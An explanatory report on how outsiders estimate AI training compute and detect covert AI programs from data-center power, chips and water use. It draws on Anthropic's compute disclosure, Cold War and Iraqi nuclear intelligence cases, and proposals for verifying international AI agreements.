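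An analyst can also start with the run and work out how much hardware it needs. If a developer is willing to wait 100 days (8.64 million seconds) for the same 10^26 FLOP:

- Speed needed = 10^26 ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 1.16 × 10^19 operations per second
- Number of H100s = 1.16 × 10^19 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15 × 40%) ≈ 29,000
- IT power = 29,000 × 1.45 kW ≈ 42 MW

That is close to the average capacity of the 403 American data centers in the Harvard-led study. Newer chips would need less power. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100e. At that ratio, the run would need a little over 30 MW.

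Under the same assumptions, the whole Horinger campus could complete a run of at most about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Huawei might instead divide the campus among ten smaller runs, or use every chip to answer customers' requests. Even at 8-bit precision and perfect utilization, Horinger could do only about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so it could not have trained a 10^28 FLOP model by itself in that time. But a run spread over several sites could exceed the limit of any one of them.

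The bound is less informative for larger sites. Colossus 2, which has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in less than three days. In 100 days, it could perform at most about 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP. An analyst who knew the site's exact capacity would still not know whether its largest run was near that limit or a fortieth of it.

### Anthropic's disclosure

AI labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders seldom learn how accurate their estimates were. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that many used considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high.

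Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on social media. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he acknowledged that the disclosure put the company at a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important for continued secrecy. California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold in their AI safety laws. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, a change McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most other companies.

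Ostrovsky's figure of about 10^26 FLOP for recent frontier models has the right order of magnitude, but it is too high for most of the year's Claude models. Nesov's earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was three times higher again. After the disclosure he revised it:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
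| Computing power used | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Precision | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The total fell by a factor of about four, although no single input changed by more than a factor of two. The new numbers are still guesses, chosen to fit under Anthropic's limit. Nesov had checked his assumptions against the profit margin on running the models, but he found that a different mix of model size and efficiency could explain the same margin. Outsiders who rely on such clues can be wrong by a factor of four without noticing any contradiction.

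The statement covers "most" of the year's models, so it may leave out the largest. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. In one calculation he assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5. If he is right, outside estimates may have been reasonable for the biggest models and too high for the rest.

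The statement also leaves out models that Anthropic hasn't released. Kaplan's charts included three such models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The company's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. An analyst who knew the size of every data center Anthropic rents could not have worked out the November model's score.

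Another difficulty is deciding what counts as training compute. McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. But developers also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI notes that regulators typically count only the smaller model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of that model's compute. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling a Mythos model. If so, much of the ability of a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could come from a model trained with more.

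Synthetic data, which other models generate, raises the same question. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its estimates, so two estimates for the same model could differ only because one includes it.

### Why outsiders guessed too high

Kaplan's main explanation is better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. An outsider who sees a much stronger model and assumes that the developer used older methods will overestimate the compute of the training run. Nesov estimates that methods introduced during 2026 made pre-training about three times as efficient. With these methods, a developer could use 10^26 FLOP to match a model that had taken 3 × 10^26.

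Analysts can try to correct for this with an average rate of improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using 38 benchmarks and no information about compute. It then estimated how quickly algorithms were becoming more efficient, and its rates were higher than those in earlier research but broadly consistent with them. But companies may differ from the average. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, although he doesn't have their data. If he is right, an industry average would give a figure that is too high for Anthropic and too low for some of its rivals.

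Reinforcement learning is another source of error. In this later stage of training, the model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results, which can improve its abilities a great deal for relatively little compute. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using pretraining loss, where a lower number means better prediction of text, and Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
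|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the strongest pre-training of the four but scored well below o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues' scale gives the same order. On it, o1 at its highest setting is 0.51 points above GPT-4o, which is almost a year's progress at the best models' rate of about 0.55 points a year. Epoch AI thinks the reinforcement learning behind o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-4o, though it isn't certain that o1 was built on that model. An analyst who attributed the improvement to a larger pre-training run would have greatly overestimated the compute.

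Reinforcement learning can also make an estimate too low. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute developers used for it was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of training compute. An analyst who used only the formula based on parameters and tokens would leave out all of this compute.

The number of chips at a site is less direct evidence of capability than pretraining loss, and even the loss doesn't reliably predict capability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the models' measured capabilities did not speed up to the same extent, and researchers disagree about why. Capability also depends on what happens after training, since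 a model with web search or coding tools can do more than the same model without them.

The largest possible error comes from assuming that a developer uses most of its chips for one run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had at least 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Under the assumptions used for Horinger, these chips could have completed a 100-day run of about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of the next year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and a 100-day run of that size would have needed only 3 percent of the chips. The rest could have been running finished models for customers, testing ideas or training other models.

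### Who is using the chips

To estimate one organization's capacity, analysts first have to work out which data centers it uses, and a data center's owner may not be its user. xAI owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100e. By May 2026 Anthropic, a direct competitor, had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The buildings, chips and cooling fans stayed the same when the user changed. Colossus 1 had made up more than half of the capacity at xAI's two Memphis sites at the end of 2025, so an analyst who missed the deal would have badly misjudged both companies' capacity.

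The problem is harder when a company uses its chips for many purposes. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 4 million were in operation. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Gemini models for other companies. Google DeepMind, its frontier lab, shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI can't tell whether DeepMind had more computing capacity than OpenAI, even though Google as a whole had more than twice as much as OpenAI.

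Meta split its chips about equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025, according to third-party estimates. The systems that choose Instagram posts are large neural networks of the same general kind as language models, so an analyst who identified every chip in a Meta building would still not know whether they were training a language model or ranking Instagram posts.

Epoch AI gets around this partly by using business information. OpenAI disclosed the total power of the data centers it rents, and reports of its cloud spending, combined with plausible rental prices, imply a similar capacity. The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, a little over 70 percent of OpenAI's own, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only just over 40 percent of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic added much of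 its capacity late in the year. A government program might leave less evidence of this kind, which exists because these companies have investors, suppliers and competitors who share information about them.

Even a correct list of the sites OpenAI rents would miss some use of its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Counting these chips might raise OpenAI's total by about 25 percent, and by 50 percent at most. An estimate of how widely people use OpenAI's models should include them, but OpenAI couldn't simply reassign them to a training run.

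Once analysts know which developer uses a data center, they still need to know how it divides its chips among training, experiments and serving customers. The developer could publish this split, as Anthropic has begun to do, and auditors could check it. Without such records, outsiders mostly have to guess from revenue and spending.

### The compute behind the research

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, despite the finding that frontier models need less of it than outsiders thought. Developers also use compute for synthetic data, reinforcement learning and the experiments that produce better algorithms, so he doesn't conclude that large data centers matter less. He also expects that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

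The spending figures show how small one run can be compared with the program around it. OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025, spread over its average capacity that year, comes to roughly $2 for an hour's use of one H100e. Then, for a run of 10^26 FLOP:

- Chip time = 29,000 H100s × 2,400 hours ≈ 70 million hours
- Cost = 70 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI. That would have paid for about 70 such runs. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023.

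Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how research compute and researchers depend on each other. Researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work, and compute is no use without ideas to test. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, in which:

- Speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

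Labor here includes work done by AI. If a developer doubled its research compute and kept its labor the same, it would progress about 1.37 times as fast. A project with a tenth of its rival's research compute but equal labor would progress at about 35 percent of the rival's speed. The exponents are assumptions, so these numbers are only illustrative.

Tadepalli disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share below 50 percent and concludes that limits on research compute would be more effective than they would be if METR's figure were right. On this view, an outside estimate of a program's total capacity helps predict how fast the program will improve, even if it reveals little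 about its latest model.

That prediction works better for a project that has to make its own discoveries than for one that can copy them. The user who started the LessWrong discussion, backslashN, worried about such copying under Plan A, a proposed international arrangement. Developers would publish their algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner.

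Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. He estimates that a newcomer with the latest methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. Copied algorithms may also help a small project less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient but a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. A 10^26 FLOP run is large enough to benefit from such techniques, and a project that already had the methods could complete it in 100 days with about 40 MW of H100s.

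## Earlier secret programs judged by their power supply and buildings

Analysts who estimate the size of a secret AI program may never learn how accurate their estimates were. Older government programs are a better test of their methods, because declassified files, inspections and later photographs have revealed what some of those programs contained. Three well-documented cases concern uranium enrichment, which separates the uranium-235 (U-235) used in a bomb from the far more common uranium-238. The enrichment methods of the 1940s and 1950s used so much electricity that a plant's power supply was a clue to its output. A fourth case, a data center in Utah, is closer to AI.

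### Oak Ridge's share of American electricity

In 1942 the US Army bought about 60,000 acres of Tennessee farmland for the Manhattan Project. By 1945, according to the National Park Service, more than 75,000 people lived there in a secret city called Oak Ridge. Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, later wrote that Oak Ridge had used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States, and the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still quotes that figure.

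Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this against government statistics and an official Army history. He used August 1945, when consumption peaked:

- Oak Ridge = about 200 million kWh for the month
- United States = 272.8 billion kWh a year ÷ 12 ≈ 22.7 billion kWh a month
- Oak Ridge's share = 0.2 ÷ 22.7 ≈ 0.9%

Nichols's figure was therefore about 16 times too high. It was also impossible, because one-seventh of national generation would have averaged about 4,400 MW, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplied Oak Ridge, had only 2,507 MW of capacity. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the TVA alone. Oak Ridge could draw up to 310 MW, about one-eighth of the TVA's capacity.

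An analyst with only national statistics would probably have missed a customer that used 0.9 percent of the national total. An analyst with the TVA's figures might have noticed it, but other wartime industries, such as aluminum, also needed a lot of power. Nobody had built an industrial enrichment plant before, so analysts had nothing to compare it with. Reed names no one who worked out the site's purpose from its electricity use. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project from spies.

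Even people sent to the secret city of Oak Ridge might not know where they were going. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Henry Lowenhaupt recalled that when the Army sent him there from a training camp in Alabama in 1944, the destination he was given was a telephone number in Knoxville. He later joined the CIA and spent years trying to find Oak Ridge's Soviet counterparts.

### A censored photograph of the Urals power grid

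In August 1958, Charles Reeves showed his colleague Lowenhaupt a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how they interpreted it. The photograph showed the control room of the Urals electricity network, with a diagram of its power stations, transmission lines and substations on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the edges of the diagram were outside the frame.

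The CIA knew of three atomic sites in the region: a plutonium complex near Kyshtym, a U-235 plant at Verkh Neyvinsk and a complex of unknown purpose near Nizhnyaya Tura. It wanted to know how much power each received. Reeves had once controlled Boston's electricity supply from a similar room.

He started with one unusually long board. The lines leaving it matched a diagram of a hydroelectric station in a Soviet trade journal. He used published reports of where those lines went to identify the next board, and then the one after that. He guessed that certain dots stood for generators. British engineers who visited two of the power stations in 1957 had found five generators at one and eight at the other, which matched the number of dots on the boards.

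The picture did not show one important power line. The Soviet press said it ran from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, and a commemorative book gave its length as 102 miles. But when Reeves measured that distance along the railroad, he reached the U-235 plant instead. Photographs from a camera balloon showed that the line bypassed the nearest industrial city. The power station at Nizhnyaya Tura therefore existed to supply the two atomic sites.

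Reeves recalled using 103 articles from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. He gave his estimates in April 1959, and a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the sites that July.

| Site | Reeves's estimate | What the U-2 photographs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW ± 15% | Estimate about 10% too high |
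| Kyshtym | 150 MW ± 30% | Nothing, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Substations arranged as he had deduced |

The 10 percent error figure is based on the CIA's own reading of the photographs rather than on Soviet meter readings, and it applies to only one site. It is still smaller than the error Epoch AI expects from counting cooling fans.

Reeves's figure for Nizhnyaya Tura was little help in working out what the site did. The site turned out to make and store nuclear weapons. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that it had also enriched uranium until the late 1950s, and that Washington knew of the site in 1959 but learned only later what it did.

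### Power without output

Reeves was right about the purpose of the Verkh Neyvinsk plant and nearly right about its power, but the CIA still had to estimate how much enriched uranium the plant made. According to Bukharin, American analysts had reasonably accurate figures by 1965 for the power going into Soviet enrichment plants but were very unsure how efficiently the plants used it.

American analysts also missed a change of technology. In 1957 Soviet engineers opened a pilot plant at Verkh Neyvinsk for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium with far less electricity than the older method, gaseous diffusion. By 1964 they had a full industrial plant there. In an intelligence estimate that year, the analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviet Union had so much gaseous diffusion capacity, which they had measured well. An outsider who estimates a model's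 abilities from a developer's chips can likewise miss improvements in algorithms.

Soviet planners worried from the start about what outsiders could see. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the atomic project's scientific director, argued for moving the first plutonium plant to a lakeside. Lake water would let it run without cooling towers, whose steam would reveal the plant, especially in winter. Others objected that pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape. The move hid the steam, but by 1965 the United States had correctly identified every Soviet site that produced plutonium or enriched uranium for weapons, including this one.

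### A tailor and a fur hat

Aerial photographs were of little use until analysts knew where to take them. The U-2's best pictures covered a strip only five miles wide, and the atomic site near Tomsk, in Siberia, was too far away for the plane to spend time searching for it, so Lowenhaupt had to pick the spot in advance.

Two of the three reports from former residents inspired little confidence. The third came from a German prisoner of war who had worked as a tailor near Tomsk. In 1949 he had seen about 12,000 prisoners pass through a nearby camp within eight days to work in a fenced area, and his supervisor had told him it would be an atomic plant. The CIA also obtained a fur hat from someone who had recently lived in the city. Laboratories found traces of slightly enriched uranium on it, but no plutonium.

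The U-2 photographed the site on August 21, 1957, and the tailor had given the correct location. Lowenhaupt had concluded from the size of the project and the uranium on the hat that it was a U-235 plant, and that the evidence was against a reactor. The photographs showed both, and one reactor was already running. They didn't show how long each part had been working, which the CIA needed to know to estimate production. The following spring, a defector who had served in a construction brigade there supplied much of the schedule.

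The flights also led to one large discovery by luck, a town of 20,000 people on Lake Balkhash that served as the headquarters of an antimissile test range. The same mission photographed a group of uranium mines, which were harder to spot than a town without a tip, and analysts took another year to find them.

### Why analysts missed Iraq's plant

Iraq began exploring electromagnetic separation in 1982. The method uses machines called calutrons, which separate beams of charged uranium atoms with powerful magnets. Y-12, the plant that used most of the electricity at Oak Ridge, relied on the same method. Iraq built its main plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and copied the design at a second site.

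In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay describe what they and other inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War. At one site, the main process building measured about 80 by 120 meters and stood between two buildings full of 1 MW transformers. A substation on the site could supply 175 MW, not far below the 200 MW available to Y-12 in 1945.

Before the inspections, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, which convinced the Americans that the site was important. They destroyed it and its twin in large air raids without knowing what either was for.

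Part of the explanation is that Iraq hid the power supply. Electricity reached Tarmiya through an underground cable from a substation several kilometers away. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the site had no security fence or visible electrical capacity. It needed no fence because the whole area was a military zone. Iraq also had a lot of idle hydroelectric capacity, so it didn't have to build a power station that might have attracted attention. Only 8 of the 70 planned separators were working when the war began, so Tarmiya was probably using a small part of the power it could draw.

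Expectations mattered at least as much. According to the Middle East Policy Council, intelligence agencies had assumed that they would detect such an energy-intensive process early, but also that nobody would choose such an outdated one. As a result, few people were looking for calutrons. Davis and Kay consider this a major error by intelligence agencies, international inspectors and independent experts. They add that these experts had not allowed for the modern electronics Iraq used to make the old design more reliable.

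Iraq's purchases didn't give the program away either. Calutrons need huge iron magnet cores, which Iraq ordered from European foundries in a rough form that wouldn't arouse suspicion and then finished at home. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes an order for six pieces that Iraq's state company for electrical industries placed with one foundry.

Gsponer (2001), a physicist, disputes the claim that nobody knew Iraq intended to use calutrons. He says he concluded this in 1979, before there was a plant to photograph, although he didn't write a report on it until 1995.

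The first inspectors ruled out centrifuges and missiles at Tarmiya, and Iraq said the site was a transformer factory. Then a defector described a huge electromagnetic separation project on which he said he had worked as an electrical engineer. His account fitted the transformers and substation, which had been there all along. Observers saw trucks moving large round objects that looked like magnet parts, and on June 28, 1991, Iraqi guards fired at inspectors as they photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks. Iraq declared the program soon afterward.

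### The Utah Data Center

The location of the data center that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, built in Bluffdale, Utah, was public. *NSA Building Massive Data Center in Utah* (Schneier, 2009) quoted a news report based on congressional budget records. The records listed the 200-acre site, tens of millions of dollars of electrical and utility work, a $9.3 million building for inspecting vehicles and a $6.8 million fence.

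The NSA also announced that the site could deliver 65 MW to its computing equipment. It kept the amount of data storage secret, so others tried to estimate it, usually in exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

Estimates of how much data the NSA's Utah Data Center could store differed more than a thousandfold. *Wired* wrote of "yottabytes", each a million exabytes, according to Reason's *NSA May Be Spending a Mint on a Data Storage Facility*. William Binney, a former NSA technical director, estimated 5,000 exabytes, as Michigan Public (2013) reported. Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, estimated 12 exabytes from blueprints obtained by *Forbes*, according to KSL's *NSA center may hold less data than expected, blueprints show*. The Lux Ex Umbra blog post *Capacity of the Utah Data Center* (2013) estimated 7 to 10 exabytes and reported that the internet engineer Paul Vixie expected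 fewer than 3.

The highest of these figures is more than 300,000 times the lowest, but the site's 65 MW power supply rules out the top of the range. Kahle put storage power at about 4.2 MW per exabyte. At that rate, one yottabyte would have needed about 65,000 times the site's supply, and Binney's 5,000 exabytes would have needed more than 300 times as much as the site had. Lux Ex Umbra suggests that Binney may have meant future growth, since he had also given a court a figure in the tens of exabytes.

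The blog's own estimate used two methods:

- From power: 30 MW at opening ÷ 4.2 MW per exabyte ≈ 7 exabytes
- From floor space: 3,300 to 4,000 racks × 2.5 petabytes ≈ 8.3 to 10 exabytes

Kahle estimated 12 exabytes by assuming 10,000 racks of 1.2 petabytes each (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte). His total is close to the other estimate but doesn't confirm it, because he assumed far more racks in the same space and half as much storage in each, and the two differences nearly canceled out. Lux Ex Umbra also allowed that the total might reach 15 to 20 exabytes if the NSA kept some data on tape. The agency classified the capacity, so outsiders can't tell which estimate was closest.

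### What the water bills showed

The Salt Lake Tribune then asked for the center's water records. Gizmodo reported that an NSA official objected in a letter, arguing that anyone who knew the rate of water use could work out the site's "computing power and capabilities". Utah's records committee voted 5–0 to release the records, according to Fox News.

Water use at the NSA's data center peaked at 6.2 million gallons in July 2013, AP reported, or 200,000 gallons a day. The Army Corps of Engineers had predicted a million gallons a day. James Bamford, who has written several books about the NSA, guessed that the center wasn't fully running. But Mark Monroe, an executive at a firm that designs data centers, told Data Center Knowledge that engineers plan for the hottest hour of the hottest day, and that a fully loaded site might average only 20 to 30 percent of that peak. July's use was 20 percent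 of the prediction, so the building could have been either partly empty or full.

Later records support Bamford. From October 2024 to September 2025 the center used more than 126 million gallons of water, according to Grist, or about 10.5 million gallons a month, far above the 2013 peak. The NSA could have changed its cooling equipment, but the simplest explanation is that it had installed many more computers. Reporters could follow this growth from the bills, but they couldn't learn from them what the computers did. The bills also revealed little about the site's maximum size that wasn't already known, since the NSA had published the 65 MW figure.

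### How AI data centers differ

In all these cases, outsiders could learn a program's size more easily than its purpose. The best estimates of size came from people who already knew the site's location, as Reeves did. Outsiders usually learned the purpose from a person, such as a spy or a defector, or from a physical trace like the uranium on the hat. The record probably makes the analysts look more successful than they were, because it leaves out any program that nobody discovered.

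The purpose of an AI data center should be even harder to infer. A calutron plant could do little except separate isotopes, so once inspectors recognized the equipment, they knew what Iraq was doing. A data center can switch between training and serving customers, and neither use leaves physical traces on people's clothing. Ordinary data centers are also common, whereas few innocent buildings of a uranium plant's size could be mistaken for one once analysts knew what to look for.

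Suppliers should reveal more about an AI program than they did about earlier secret programs. Iraq could order iron from an ordinary foundry, but a state that wants the best AI chips has to buy them from a handful of companies, make its own or smuggle them. Public records may also improve. A Utah law that took effect in July 2026 requires large new data centers to report their water use, according to the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*. The law exempts centers that were already operating or under construction, including the NSA's.

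AI programs also change faster. Reeves took eight months to turn a magazine picture into an estimate, and the Urals plants had changed little when the U-2 flew over them. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI site has recently doubled every seven months, so an estimate that took as long as his could be only half the true figure by the time it was finished.

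## How large a state project would be, and how much could stay hidden

A government could hide a small AI project more easily than a large one, so it helps to know how large a serious project might be. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates this for the United States. It assumes that the government starts a project that takes over the private sector's AI resources and costs about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak.

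Berg and Ho concluded that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, using about 500 times as much compute as the largest run at the time and 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. They neither recommended nor predicted the project, and they left open how secret it would be.

### What the money would buy

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. Apollo's peak was about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho supposed that the government spends the larger sum for three years, that 80 percent of it goes on hardware, and that chips improve by 30 percent a year in performance per dollar:

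- Hardware spending = $244 billion × 80% ≈ $195 billion a year
- Peak speed after three years ≈ 3.4 × 10^22 operations per second at 8-bit precision
- Training compute = 3.4 × 10^22 × 40% utilization × 8.64 million seconds (100 days) ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

They also worked from the supply of chips, extrapolating Nvidia's revenue and the American share of the world's AI compute to estimate that the project could gather about 27 million H100e. They put a 100-day run on these chips at around 3 × 10^29 FLOP. At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, the result is 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP, close to their headline figure. Such a project would use most of the country's AI chips and leave few to serve customers.

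Berg and Ho gave several reasons for doubt. A government might start such a project during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia could lose its supplier. Demand on this scale would raise chip prices. Developers also need time for smaller experiments before a very large run, and having more chips doesn't shorten that time.

### Why 7.4 GW is probably too low

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW of power, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. The true figure is probably much higher. They started from a server with eight H100s, which needs 10.2 kW, and a PUE of 1.1. If the project used only H100s, it would need:

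- 27 million ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW × 1.1 ≈ 38 GW

Going from 38 to 7.4 GW is a fivefold reduction. Berg and Ho assumed that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, but a fivefold gain at that rate takes almost five years, and the project would buy most of its chips sooner. Much of the remaining reduction probably comes from their assumed utilization of 40 percent. A chip doing 40 percent of its peak arithmetic still draws far more than 40 percent of its peak power, because it uses electricity while it waits for data.

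Real sites also suggest a figure higher than Berg and Ho's 7.4 GW. At Stargate Abilene's ratio of power to computing, 27 million H100e would need about 31 GW of facility power. Berg and Ho's budget of $732 billion over three years would pay for about 24 GW, at the $30 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates is typical. The 7.4 GW figure would be realistic only if nearly all the chips were of a later generation. At the ratio Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth Omaha building in 2028, the same computing capacity would need 5.3 GW of IT power.

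The table translates 7.4 GW and 24 GW into things that outsiders could look for, using sites from earlier sections as measuring rods.

| Trace | At 7.4 GW | At 24 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost at $30 billion per GW | $222 billion | $720 billion |
| Buildings the size of Abilene's | about 50 | about 160 |
| Substations of 150 MW, as in Memphis | about 50 | 160 |
| Cooling towers the size of Omaha's | about 220 | about 730 |
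| Multiple of Oak Ridge's peak power | 24 | 77 |

Even the smaller project would have about seven times the IT power that Colossus 2 had in August 2026. Analysts could count the cooling towers at Omaha, so they would easily notice 220 towers.

The chips would be just as hard to hide, because other buyers would notice the shortage. If a world stock of 20 million H100e grew 2.6-fold in a year, as Epoch AI's growth rate implies, it would gain 32 million. A project that took 27 million would use more than four-fifths of that year's additions. Broadcom would need more than three years to fill the same order at the rate it shipped TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

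Berg and Ho didn't expect electricity to hold the project back. Developers planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas generation in 2027 that had not been planned six years earlier, and the government could direct this capacity to the project. It could also expand a site such as Abilene, where developers had planned 3.4 GW, and requisition power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. Bringing Abilene to 7.4 GW would take only about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity, while a 24 GW project would need more than 13 percent.

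Since July 2025, private companies have moved toward the scale Berg and Ho imagined for a government. The gas plant that Cleanview linked to Amazon would produce 7.5 GW, and Anthropic has contracted for 15 GW. The world's stock of AI chips has probably passed the equivalent of 27 million H100s. A large new campus would therefore stand out less among private projects than in 2025, although outsiders could still see and measure it.

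The case for a single enormous training run has weakened. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be more than 2,000 times larger. A government could want 27 million H100-equivalents (H100e) for experiments and running automated AI researchers, but it could build a serious project with much less. A 10^26 FLOP run needs only about 40 MW of H100s for 100 days.

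### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Analysts know where to look when a campus is announced, but to rule out a covert project they would have to account for the chips everywhere else. Public data are far too incomplete for that. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* described a dataset of more than 500 machines that held an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Even Epoch AI's newer database probably covers less than half.

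Researchers have therefore studied how governments could check on one another by agreement. Scher and Thiergart, who preferred tracking chips to searching for buildings, described two ways to locate the chips. In one, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This needs no new technology, but the host government has to let the inspectors in.

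Alternatively, servers in known places could estimate a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, since replies from distant chips take longer to arrive. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so designers would first have to make chips more resistant to tampering.

Both methods must start with a complete count of the chips, from owners' declarations, inspections or factory records. Chips missed in this count may escape all later checks too, so smuggling directly threatens verification. Kondi found that restricted chips still reach China by several routes. Export controls help in one respect, because they concentrate the chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate.

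An agreement might exempt small data centers to spare their owners the cost of inspections. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a state determined to cheat could link several exempt sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, for one large training run. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) wrote that inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing follows the rules, that owners have accounted for all use of known data centers, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they proposed six largely independent layers of verification.

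| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | States may not trust the suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters help estimate total use, and trusted computers re-run declared work | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
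| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Results depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries find the results hard to check |

Baker and colleagues list satellite images, along with open-source information, among "less robust" supplements rather than as one of the six. The group includes Heim, the early skeptic of satellite tracking.

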